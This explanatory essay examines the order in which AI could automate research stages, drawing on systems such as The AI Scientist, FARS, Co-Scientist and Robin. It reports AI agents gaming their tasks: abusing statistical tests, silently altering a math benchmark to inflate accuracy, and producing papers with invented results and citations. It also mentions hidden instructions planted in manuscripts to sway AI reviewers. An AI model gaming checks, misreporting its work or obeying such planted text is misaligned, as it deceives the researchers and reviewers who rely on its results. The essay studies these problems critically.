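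That decision is harder than it looks, and people have to keep revisiting it. Prime Intellect's agents had to train each record attempt eight times from fixed random starting points, and the average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would reach about once in a thousand attempts. The company added such rules because agents in earlier runs had abused the statistical test. A blog post about another contest, which rewards the fastest training of an image classifier, has a title that credits Fable 5 with both skills: *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. ("Sota" is short for "state of the art", and specification gaming means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.)

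Many research problems have no suitable score. METR looks for problems with a clear measure, steady past progress and results that are cheap to check. It warns that choosing problems this way simplifies research and could make agents look more useful than they are. Even in AI research, testing a new way of training the largest models may cost millions of dollars in computing.

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in AI safety research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing these measures. They also question whether agents need good research judgement, since a varied set of ideas and enough experiments might be enough. That is plausible once a good score exists, but choosing the score takes judgement. In the shadow evaluations, where agents had to find their own measures, one agent counted cheerful words to decide whether a model had become cheerful.

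In the training-schedule project, an agent with enough computing power could try hundreds of schedules overnight and would probably find one with a lower test error than the researcher's. But if the classifiers are meant for a hospital whose scanners produce slightly different images from those in the test, the best schedule on the test might be the wrong one to use, and the agent's experiments wouldn't show this. Someone would have to notice the difference and change how the schedules are scored.

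## Should paper writing be automated last?

Most of the searches described above ended with a score that someone still had to interpret. That interpretation is the work of paper writing, and AI does much of it well. In AutoHRS, agents came closer to human researchers in writing than in ideas or experiment plans, and authors at Agents4Science left more of the writing than of the hypotheses to AI. These results suggest that writing will be among the first stages AI masters.

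One could still recommend automating paper writing last, because a paper goes out to reviewers and other researchers who often see nothing of the work behind it, while a bad idea or a failed run stays inside the laboratory. On this argument, a person should write the paper even after machines have taken over the earlier stages. End-to-end systems test this argument because they produce finished papers with little human checking along the way.

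### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built with several universities. It works in four phases.

In the first stage, a language model builds an archive of ideas in a chosen area of machine learning. Each entry has a title, a reason for pursuing the idea and an experiment plan. The system then searches the web and a database of papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to published work. This filter removes some duplicates, but it doesn't test whether the remaining ideas are good.

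The second phase runs the experiments. One version of the system starts from human-written code and works through its plan in order. The other writes its own code and searches a tree of attempts, each with its own plan, program, results and plots. The system marks an attempt as faulty if the program crashes or if a model that can read images flags the plots as unclear or misleading. It then extends several attempts at once, either repairing a faulty one or improving a promising one. The search first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and varies or removes components to see which matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best attempt as the starting point for the next.

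In the third phase, the system fills in a conference template section by section, using its notes and plots. It searches for related papers in 20 rounds and writes a justification for each one it might cite.

The last phase is an automated review. A model writes five reviews of the paper and then combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, after its training data ended. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, but they made the opposite kind of mistake:

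| Reviewer | Share of rejected papers it would accept | Share of accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer | 52% | 17% |

The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences. Even so, a reviewer that accepts half of the papers a conference rejected does a poor job of screening out weak ones.

### Three manuscripts at a workshop

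Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's manuscripts to human peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. They had the organisers' consent and approval from a university ethics board. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones.

One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two fell short. The researchers had agreed beforehand to withdraw any AI-generated submission, and they withdrew the successful paper because the field had not yet settled how to disclose and evaluate such work.

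The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. It also welcomed negative results, and the accepted paper reported one. The research team's own reviewers agreed that this paper was good enough for the workshop, but thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, there would be about a 22% chance that one or none of the three would be accepted, so the test can't show whether the system was worse than the workshop's human authors.

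People chose the most promising outputs at every stage but didn't edit the manuscripts. One of their criteria was whether the code correctly carried out the idea. A reviewer who reads only the manuscript can't check this, so the team had removed one of the main risks of an AI-written paper before review. Lu and colleagues list faults of the system in general, including underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations.

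### 166 papers from one system

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a test with much less selection in *FARS*. Their Fully Automated Research System started with nine suggested topics in AI and was free to explore others. In 417 hours, with access to 160 graphics processors, it produced 166 papers on 67 topics. The run cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper, roughly a third of what Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid a researcher on average to carry out one idea.

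Tang and colleagues kept the weak papers and negative results, and recruited volunteers to review the collection. The reviewers could open each paper's code, logs and raw results. They gave each paper an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average rating over 282 reviews of 140 papers was 3.17, and no reviewer gave more than a 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two averaged 6.

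Reviewers criticised the papers' experiments in 93% of reviews and their writing in only 20%. On a scale from 1 to 4, the papers averaged 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. Overall ratings also correlated more strongly with contribution (0.74) than with presentation (0.45), so better writing would not have helped these papers much.

The reviewers formally reported an integrity problem in 39 of the 140 papers. Tang and colleagues also had a language model sort the reviewers' written comments, which turned up more problems than the formal reports:

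| Problem | Share of reviews that mention it | Mentions that came with a formal report |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as an unfair comparison | 22.7% | 22 of 64 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 13.1% | 19 of 37 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 7.8% | 20 of 22 |
| Invented results | 7.4% | 16 of 21 |
| Invented citations | 5.7% | 13 of 16 |

These figures show the kinds of fault that a readable paper can hide. We can't use them to judge how much worse FARS is than people, because nobody audited human papers in the same way.

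### What a fluent paper can hide

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the papers that research agents write as impressive-looking but often not free of errors. This is a problem for reviewers because they have traditionally been able to treat careless writing as a warning of careless work, and they lose that warning when a machine writes every paper equally smoothly. MLR-Bench had already found AI papers that scored much higher for clarity than for soundness.

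*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that auditing AI-run research from the paper alone detected four kinds of fault about as well as guessing. Auditing that also used the code and the logs of every step did significantly better on all four. One of the faults was choosing which results to report after seeing them all. In the training-schedule project, a system might try twelve versions of the new schedule and write up the best one as if it had been the plan from the start. Every number in the paper would be correct, but the other eleven versions would appear only in the logs.

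The FARS reviews suggest that access to the record helps people too. Reviewers reported integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a rating of 0, but in only 2% of those that gave a 6. This is partly because a reviewer who discovers invented results will give a low rating. Reviewers also miss problems. Of the three who rated one paper 6, 6 and 4, only one raised concerns about the files behind it.

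Having a person write the paper would help only if it made them look at the evidence. A person who opens all thirty runs before describing them might notice that the step size never changed, but one who writes from an agent's summary would repeat the agent's mistakes. A laboratory could get the same protection by requiring a person to read the results, whoever writes the paper.

### The load on reviewers

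Papers that are easy to generate also take up other people's time. Lu and colleagues warn that automated paper generation could overwhelm peer review and let people inflate their research credentials. To review the papers that FARS had produced in 17 days, Tang and colleagues selected 88 of 583 volunteers, and 55 of them submitted at least one review. After about three weeks of reviewing, 26 papers had no reviews and only 47 had three.

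At the same pace, one such system would write about 3,500 papers a year for roughly $4 million. At three reviews per paper, they would need more than 10,000 reviews. Nobody has to submit all of them, and Tang and colleagues sent only a small selection to a preprint archive, after people had checked the facts, citations and supporting files. But other researchers do the reviewing, so an author has little reason to hold back a paper that cost $1,120 and might be accepted.

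Automated reviewers could handle the volume, but they would accept too many weak papers. One gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from the human reviewers. Ding and colleagues add that some manuscripts contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI reviewers into giving favourable reviews.

Keeping people in charge of writing would slow the flow of papers, since no laboratory could write 166 papers by hand in 17 days. But it would delay good results as much as bad ones, and it would be almost impossible to enforce, because an editor can't reliably tell who wrote a paragraph. Limits on submissions per author, or a rule that AI-run work must come with its code and logs, would address the problem more directly. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommends that journals and conferences require the code and logs.

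### Which stages have trustworthy checks

If the worry is that nobody can tell good AI work from bad, the stages with the weakest checks should be automated last. AI systems can produce research claims that other people often lack the means to check, a problem Ding and colleagues call the verification gap. In an August 2026 survey of 24 research systems, they found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the execution records or the random starting values needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that their ideas were new.

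Their account of the checks at each stage comes to roughly this:

| Stage | Usual check | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Idea generation | A person or model rates how new and plausible the idea looks | Weakest, because the rating can't show that the idea is right |
| Experiment design | Someone confirms that the plan is specific and the experiment runs | Weak, because few systems check for unfair comparisons or too few repeats |
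| Implementation | Tests and measured results | Strongest |
| Paper writing | Someone compares claims with the cited sources | Possible in principle, but unreliable so far |
| Review by AI | One model judges another's work | Weak unless there is outside evidence |

The percentages are approximate. One person assigned the main set of labels, and a second, working only from abstracts, agreed with 90% of the labels for released material but only 60% of those for novelty checks. The broad ordering is easier to trust because it fits the experiments in earlier sections, where programs could score code but experts struggled to recognise good ideas.

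By this standard, writing should come after implementation but well before ideas. A program can confirm that a reference exists and that a number in the text matches the results. Checking whether the reference supports the text is harder. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which the cited sources fully supported only about half of the sentences. They also report that models trained to judge whether a source supports a sentence reach only about 80% on a common measure of accuracy.

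These checks also miss whatever a paper leaves out. A checker can find every claim in a report true and still not notice that the report leaves out the most difficult question. Automatic checks of charts usually test whether a chart is readable, and seldom recalculate the plotted values from the data. A paper could pass all of these checks and still give the wrong impression of what the experiment found.

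### What people changed in a machine's draft

The best evidence on how to divide the work comes from a later Sakana AI system, which Lange, Grillotti and colleagues released in October 2026 and described in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026). They built it for people to steer because they think fully autonomous research agents have a limited "ideation radius" and settle for small improvements on what they already have. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on retrieving telecom support tickets, also found that agents tended to make local adjustments rather than larger design changes.

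The team used a development version of The Agentic Scientist to study Error Diffusion, an old method of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard technique. People chose the topic, the tests and the rules that a valid version of the method had to follow. The system proposed versions, ran the experiments and drafted a paper. People checked and revised the draft, and the team submitted it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk.

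Before submission, people deleted 10.7% of the draft and added new text equal to 17.5% of its length. The machine's draft therefore considerably reduced the writing work, even if the researchers were lenient toward their own system. But some of the smallest edits mattered most. In the draft, the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one on a set of control tasks. The researchers added proper statistical analysis and, where the results were comparable, changed the wording to "performs on par with". They also removed several citations that did not support the sentences citing them, and added a missing reference to the original work on Error Diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page.

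An editor checking only the prose would have had no reason to change the sentence about exceeding the standard method, because only a check against the results could have shown that it was wrong.

Lange and colleagues also describe a machine's draft that improved the research. In another project, the system designed an algorithm that searches for good solutions by trial and error, and chose among candidates by how well they trained a simulated four-legged robot. The draft included a caveat that the algorithm might not work as well on other tasks, so the researchers tried it on seven more simulated robots. It matched or beat a well-established algorithm on five.

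Scientists often find holes in their reasoning when they try to write it down, which is usually a reason for them to do their own writing. The robot example suggests that reading a draft can have a similar effect. If drafts take almost no effort to produce, a laboratory can also have one written much earlier. In the training-schedule project, an agent could draft the results section before the first run, with blanks for the numbers. A reader might then see that the paper was supposed to explain why the new schedule works, but that none of the planned measurements could show it. Discovering this after thirty runs would waste much more time and compute.

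### What an audit can catch

Both FARS and The Agentic Scientist check their own papers. FARS traces numbers and tables back to the saved results. The Agentic Scientist records the source of each claim, and in every round of revision a separate agent looks for numbers or conclusions that go beyond the evidence. These checks should catch many of the invented results and citations that worry critics of automated writing, and they can run on every paper with little work for reviewers.

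These audits can't catch everything, because they compare the paper with the record, and the record itself may be misleading. Lange and colleagues had agents improve the training of a model that solves mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one set-up, the agent also changed the test. For example, it let the model answer each problem several times and scored the most common answer instead of a single one. This raised the accuracy without improving the training. The system's automatic checks did not flag the change, because nobody had specified that the test must stay the same, and the researchers found it only by inspecting the programs themselves.

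A paper based on those runs could have matched its files perfectly, and it might even have scored well with an automated reviewer. In 70 other projects that Lange and colleagues ran, an AI reviewer tended to give higher scores to papers with better numerical results (correlation 0.44).

Rerunning the code would not have helped either, because the altered test would have produced the same inflated number. The auditor would have needed to ask whether the number measured what the paper was about. That is a question of interpretation, and a person has to be willing to examine the work behind the draft to answer it.

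### Drafting and deciding what the results show

Writing a paper involves both drafting the text, and deciding what the results show and how strongly to say it. These two jobs can be automated separately. AI is already useful for drafting, and people or programs can check much of the text. Deciding what the results show depends on research judgement, and the checks on it are much weaker.

FARS already has one agent decide what the paper can claim and link each central claim to its evidence before another agent writes the text. This is meant to keep out claims that would be included only because they read well. Yet reviewers complained of overinterpreted results in 17.7% of reviews, so dividing the work between two agents doesn't by itself make the first agent's decisions sound.

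The case for automating writing last is persuasive for decisions about what the results show, but weak for drafting. Ding and colleagues warn that people who review an agent's output may adopt its framing instead of testing the claim independently. A polished draft makes that easy, so a researcher should decide what the results show before reading the agent's version.

Suppose the new training schedule lowers the average test error on two image datasets and raises it slightly on the third. The researcher could look at all thirty runs and write down that the schedule helped on two of the three datasets, and that five repeats are too few to tell whether the third result is a real failure. An agent could then draft the paper around those conclusions, and a program could check its numbers and references. If the draft claimed that the new schedule "generally improves accuracy", the researcher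 could compare that claim with what they wrote down.

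## Does the best order depend on the field?

Which stages AI takes over first depends partly on what experiments a field needs. So far, nearly all the experiments in automated research have been computer programs, which an agent can write, run and repair within hours. In a biology laboratory, someone may have to grow cells for a week before a test can start, and a mathematician may not need an experiment at all.

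In biology, AI often proposes ideas and plans experiments while people do the bench work, so the ideas-first order is already in use. Two examples are Google's Co-Scientist, formerly called AI co-scientist, and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse. *Nature* published papers on both on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams want a scientist to stay involved throughout.

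### What Co-Scientist proposed

Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. A researcher gives it a goal, and one agent proposes hypotheses from the literature. Another criticises them as a peer reviewer would, and a third runs a tournament that compares them in pairs. Other agents combine and refine the winners. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases. These checks can expose claims that contradict known facts but can't show that a new claim is true.

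An AI system proposed drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists picked five of its 30 highest-ranked proposals for early tests, and three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes tests on four types of leukaemia cell and one type of non-cancerous cell. One compound, KIRA6, worked best against one type of leukaemia cell and less well against two others. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish but never become treatments, so these results justify more tests but little else.

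*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared drug targets chosen by Co-Scientist with targets chosen by a scientist. The researchers asked Co-Scientist how liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage, depends on epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence. The system suggested drugs against three kinds of protein. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, read the literature and picked two other targets. The team then tested drugs against all five in organoids, small clusters of human cells that reproduce some features of a liver.

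Drugs against two of the system's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against its third target failed and was toxic, and neither of Peltz's choices worked. This is encouraging, but five targets is a very small sample. If two of the five were going to work and the system had been assigned three at random, it would have received both working targets 30% of the time. Peltz also had to choose different targets from the system's, so the comparison can't show whether he would have picked its two successes himself.

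Critics dispute how new the successful ideas were. One of the two was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. When Google first announced its liver results in early 2025, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said the drugs were "all well established to be antifibrotic", as Futurism reported. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that a few papers had already linked one of the drugs to liver fibrosis, but presents it as a lead that was hard to find. Both views could be right, because an idea that a few specialists know can still be useful to a laboratory that had not considered it.

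In another well-known test of Co-Scientist, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London used a problem in the evolution of drug-resistant bacteria that they had thought about for more than ten years. The college's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that they deliberately chose a question they had explored in unpublished experiments. Co-Scientist suggested that the bacteria might be hijacking pieces of DNA from viruses that infect bacteria. The team said having this hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work.

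However, ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), a commentary that relies on *New Scientist*, reports that Co-Scientist had received a 2023 paper by the same group containing a version of the hypothesis. If so, the test is good evidence that it can recognise a promising lead but weak evidence that it can invent one. Also, the researchers could judge the answer immediately only because they had already done the laboratory work.

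### What Robin did and what people did

Robin takes over more of a project than Co-Scientist, because it also analyses the results and uses them to propose the next experiment. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave it the name of a disease: dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The work then went back and forth between the system and the laboratory:

| Step | Robin | People |
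|---|---|---|
| First round | Proposed ten disease mechanisms, chose one and ranked 30 possible drugs | Tested the top five candidates |
| Follow-up | Analysed the results and recommended measuring gene activity | Ran the experiment and prepared the raw data |
| Second round | Proposed more drugs and analysed the results | Tested ten of them and checked the analysis |

Robin proposed finding a drug that makes certain cells at the back of the eye clear away more debris than they normally do. The best candidate in the first round, Y-27632, blocks a group of enzymes called ROCK. In the second round, another ROCK inhibitor did better: ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

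The size of the improvement is uncertain. Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, but a person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The person also removed background light from the measurements, but Ghareeb and colleagues report that there was very little of it, so this doesn't obviously explain the difference. Both analyses support testing ripasudil further, but a laboratory deciding how much to spend on it would want to know which figure was right.

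Robin's analyses can also differ between runs on the same data. The system can run ten analyses and look for a consensus, which reduces the effect of random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that all ten share.

People had to complete part of the experiment design because Robin wrote outlines, not protocols that someone could follow exactly at the bench. Robin also recommended using fragments of light-sensitive cells as the debris, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, adds that people wrote the manuscript. AI produced the ideas, much of the design and most of the analysis, while people did the bench work and writing.

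The *Nature* version goes further than the 2025 preprint. FutureHouse reports tests in cells taken from human retinas and a second candidate drug, KL001, which would work by changing the cells' daily rhythm (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, updated May 2026). Neither drug has yet gone through the clinical trials needed to show that it helps people with the disease.

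Robin's originality is also in dispute. Other scientists had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Tran that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed them for the dry form of the disease. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps such cells clear debris. Robin seems to have connected existing findings, as AI idea generators often do.

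Finding new uses for old drugs is a good task for a system that recombines what it reads, because an idea doesn't have to be original to help patients. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in both *Nature* papers as largely straightforward proposals that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. Experiment design is also easier, because a laboratory that has a suitable test can use it for every candidate. The papers' results are therefore weaker evidence about biological questions that need a new kind of experiment.

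### When robots do the bench work

The order changes when a laboratory has robots. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the robot scientists Adam and Eve were testing substances in yeast cells as early as 2008, evaluating the results and deciding what to try next. Adam studied yeast genes, and its successor Eve looked for drugs. In these narrow areas, machines ran experiments and chose hypotheses long before a language model could propose a project from a plain description of a goal.

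Ross King, who developed both robots, has since added language models to this kind of laboratory with colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The university announced the results on 30 September 2026 in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026).

In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), the hypotheses come from a search program and a statistical model, not from the language models. The program first searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns. One pattern might describe strains that grow poorly in lithium. The statistical model then links each pattern to the levels of amino acids inside the cells. If the strains that grow poorly in lithium also tend to contain little arginine, the system can predict that extra arginine will help yeast survive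 lithium. This method produced 1,933 hypotheses.

Language models turn a selected hypothesis into an experiment plan and then into instructions for the machines. The system chooses a control, usually a different amino acid that should not have the same effect. Robots grow the yeast with and without the nutrient and the source of stress, and instruments measure its growth and chemical contents. Software analyses the results and stores them, including those that contradict the hypothesis, in a database.

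Brunnsåker and colleagues report results for nine hypotheses about whether a nutrient makes yeast more or less resistant to a particular stress:

| Effect on resistance | Nutrient and stress |
|---|---|
| As predicted | Arginine and caffeine; glutamate and spermine; aminoadipate and formic acid |
| Opposite to the prediction | Glutamate and formic acid; glutamine and acetic acid; lysine and high sugar |
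| No clear effect | Arginine and lithium; proline and lactic acid; proline and formic acid |

Six of the nine combinations had a clear effect, and the system correctly predicted the direction of the effect in three of those six, which is no better than guessing would do on average. Nine hypotheses are too few to measure the system's accuracy, but these results are no evidence that it can predict an effect's direction.

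Only the caffeine experiment confirmed a whole hypothesis. The added arginine built up inside the cells as predicted and made caffeine more harmful. The control amino acid had a smaller effect. In the spermine experiment, glutamate made the yeast less resistant, but it did not clearly build up inside the cells. Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that a substance the cells make from glutamate was responsible.

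The aminoadipate finding shows the system learning from its own data. A statistical model used the results of an earlier formic acid experiment to rank substances that might affect resistance, and the team tested the highest-ranked one the laboratory had. Aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, but the result is harder to interpret because aminoadipate and formic acid were each highly toxic on their own. The system also checked one hypothesis about proline and formic acid without a new experiment, because an earlier one had used proline as its control.

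Some wrong predictions still led to discoveries. The system predicted that lysine would make yeast more sensitive to high sugar, but lysine protected the yeast. A laboratory that measures effects in both directions can learn something from a poor hypothesis if it has the resources to run the experiment.

People prepared stock solutions, occasionally moved plates of cells between machines, transferred files between unconnected computers, and reviewed the safety of proposed experiments. They had already defined what the system could investigate. The system considered only effects that the laboratory's equipment could produce and measure, so the robots' abilities limited its ideas. King also told the university that people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics.

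This laboratory doesn't fit the ideas-first order, because its makers automated the ideas and the experiments together, within a type of question they had chosen. Language models made it easier to plan different experiments, but they struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions and sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong.

### Proof instead of experiment

In mathematics, a proof takes the place of an experiment. The idea is a strategy for proving or disproving a statement, and carrying it out means working through every step. If someone writes the proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. Mathematics needs little experiment design, because the statement already determines what counts as success.

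On some problems, a single example is enough to make progress. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that automated methods have improved the known bounds on decades-old open problems by producing many candidate solutions and scoring each one. A bound is a limit on how large or small an unknown number can be.

Suppose the problem is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size, without overlapping, in a space with many dimensions. A system that finds an arrangement with more balls than the previous record has raised the lower bound, and a program can quickly confirm that none of the balls overlap. But finding this arrangement doesn't prove that no other arrangement has more.

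In a search like this, AI can supply both the idea and its execution, while people supply the question. If AI writes a formal proof instead, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this takes far less work than checking the whole proof. Proof checking doesn't show whether a question is worth asking. Generations of mathematicians have already decided that famous problems are, but an AI system that invents its own definitions and conjectures could prove thousands of correct theorems that don't interest anyone.

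### Cheap tests and clear results

These cases differ in what a test costs and how much its result settles:

| Setting | Cost of a test | What the result settles | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug research with Co-Scientist or Robin | Days or weeks of bench work | Whether a drug affects cells, but not whether it helps patients | Set the goal, chose what to test and ran the experiments |
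| Chalmers yeast laboratory | Robot time and materials, with some manual work | Whether a nutrient changes growth, but often not why | Set the limits, supplied materials and checked safety |
| Mathematics | Computing, often very little for each candidate | Whether a formal proof is valid or a candidate beats the record | Posed the problems |

Automation seems to get furthest where testing is cheap and results are clear, at any stage of research. This pattern also fits computational research, where agents have done best when a program could score their ideas. Zitnik similarly contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

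The work that a field can automate can also change. A laboratory that buys robots may be able to automate tasks that another laboratory in the same field must leave to people. But robots can't remove every delay. Before each of Robin's drug tests, the cells had to grow until they covered the plate and then mature for another seven days.

The rule is about how far AI can go without people, and for supervised work the order may be the reverse. Suppose an AI system raises the share of proposed drugs that work from one in twenty to one in ten. A laboratory then needs about ten tests to find a working drug instead of twenty. If each test costs $1, the system saves about $10, but if each costs $5,000, it saves about $50,000. Good suggestions are worth more when testing is expensive, so biologists have a strong reason to use AI for ideas even if they can't automate anything else.

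A cheap, clear test can also mislead if it measures a substitute for the real goal. Robin could rank drugs by how well cells cleared fluorescent beads, and an automated laboratory could repeat that test thousands of times, but the top-ranked drug might still do nothing for a patient's sight. More automation would find the highest-scoring drug sooner without making the test better at predicting which drugs help patients.

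Safety is another reason not to automate research fully. At Chalmers, people reviewed proposed experiments even though robots could carry them out. Google tested Co-Scientist for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work, and added filters to flag unethical research goals. If robots make dangerous experiments easier to run, human review of the plan before the experiment starts becomes more important.

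Scientists may also prefer to keep work that AI could do. Lana Sinapayen, an AI researcher at Sony Computer Science Laboratories, said that generating hypotheses is the most enjoyable part of her job and asked why she would want to hand it over and keep only the hard work. A biologist could similarly prefer a robot that moves lab plates to Co-Scientist, even if Co-Scientist makes good suggestions.

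## What does the order imply for full automation of research?

When AI takes over one stage of a project, the other stages still take as long as before. The gain for the whole project depends on that stage's share of the work and on how much checking the AI's output needs. Two simple models, one of time and one of money, show the effect on research as a whole. Both use invented numbers, so they can show how the factors interact but can't predict how large the gains will be.

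### How much time one stage can save

Suppose a stage takes up a share f of a project's time, and AI makes that stage s times as fast. The stage now takes f / s of the original time, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used this reasoning to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be split across many processors. If AI speeds up several stages, the sum includes a separate f / s term for each.

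In an imaginary project, ideas and design take 25% of the time, implementation 55% and writing 20%. The project then speeds up by these factors:

| What AI speeds up | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and design | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Implementation | 1.98 | 2.20 |
| Implementation and writing | 3.08 | 3.88 |
| Everything | 10 | 100 |

Automating ideas and design first would speed up this project much less than automating implementation first, even if AI did them perfectly, because they take up only a quarter of the time. The result would be different in a theoretical field where they take up 80% of the time. Doing them ten times as fast would make a project in that field 3.57 times as fast.

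The gain from speeding up a stage also depends on what AI has already sped up. Once implementation and writing are ten times as fast, ideas and design take up 77% of the remaining time. Making them ten times as fast then speeds up the project by another factor of 3.25, compared with 1.29 if they had been sped up first. OpenAI predicts that the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate will likewise take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

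The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking the agent's code and results takes 10% of the original project time, the overall speedup from tenfold faster implementation falls from 1.98 to 1.65. The formula also assumes the project stays the same. A researcher who can run experiments quickly may choose to run five times as many and produce a better paper in the same time.

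### What a successful idea costs

Amdahl's law ignores failure, although most new ideas fail. The second model counts the cost of all the attempts behind each success:

cost per success = (idea + test + review) / hit rate

The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that work. At 5%, a laboratory has to test 20 ideas on average to find one that works, so it pays for 20 ideas, 20 tests and 20 reviews. In this example, a human idea costs $500 and an AI idea costs $1:

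| Cost of each test and review | Hit rate, human and AI | Cost per success, human ideas | Cost per success, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 test, no review | 5% and 5% | $210,000 | $200,020 |
| $100 automated test, no review | 5% and 1% | $12,000 | $10,100 |
| $100 automated test, $200 human review | 5% and 1% | $16,000 | $30,100 |

In the first row, making ideas almost free saves only about 5%, because nearly all the money goes on tests. Even that saving requires AI's ideas to be as good as people's. If 1% of AI's ideas succeeded, each success would cost about $1 million.

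In the second row, automating the tests alone cuts the cost of a success from human ideas by 94%. Because each test then costs little, AI's ideas become the cheaper source of successes, even though they fail much more often.

The cost of human review reverses that result. At $200 per review, a success from AI ideas takes 100 tests and therefore $20,000 of review, compared with $4,000 for the 20 reviews behind a success from human ideas. AI ideas stay cheaper only if a review costs less than about $24, which buys very little of an expert's time. The verification gap, the shortage of ways to check what AI produces, therefore affects which stages are worth automating as well as how far people can trust the papers.

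A laboratory could get around this by improving the AI's ideas or by having people review only the results that an automated check marks as promising. Raising the AI's hit rate to 2% would bring the cost down to $15,050, slightly below the human figure. If the check passes one test in ten from either source and never rejects a real success, AI ideas cost $12,100 per success and human ideas $12,400. An automated check would struggle to meet that standard, and people would see the results only after the experiments had run.

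### More code, but not much more software

Software development is a useful test of the first model because AI has greatly sped up one part of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, using records of which AI tools they had adopted, and compared their activity with that of similar developers who did not use the tools.

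Developers who used autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code, made 40% more commits (saved sets of changes). The increase reached 140% when they added agents that work interactively with a developer, and 180% when they added agents that work alone. But these developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026) reports a larger contrast for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code but 20% more releases. The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

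These figures are about what Amdahl's law would predict if writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast would increase releases by 30%. The match is only rough, because commits measure activity rather than speed, and an agent may save its work more often than a person.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the small effect on releases to human bottlenecks elsewhere in the process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily AI effort can replace human effort, is only 0.25. At zero, extra AI effort is useless without extra human effort, while at very high values AI can take a person's place.

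Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so software seems to have gained even less than it would under that law. Suppose AI and human effort start out equally important, and AI effort then becomes unlimited while human effort stays the same. Under economists' usual formula, output would double at an elasticity of 0.5 but grow by only 26% at 0.25. One possible reason for software's smaller gain is that Amdahl's law assumes people can put all the time they save into the remaining work. In a company, the developers who now write code faster may not be the people who review and release it.

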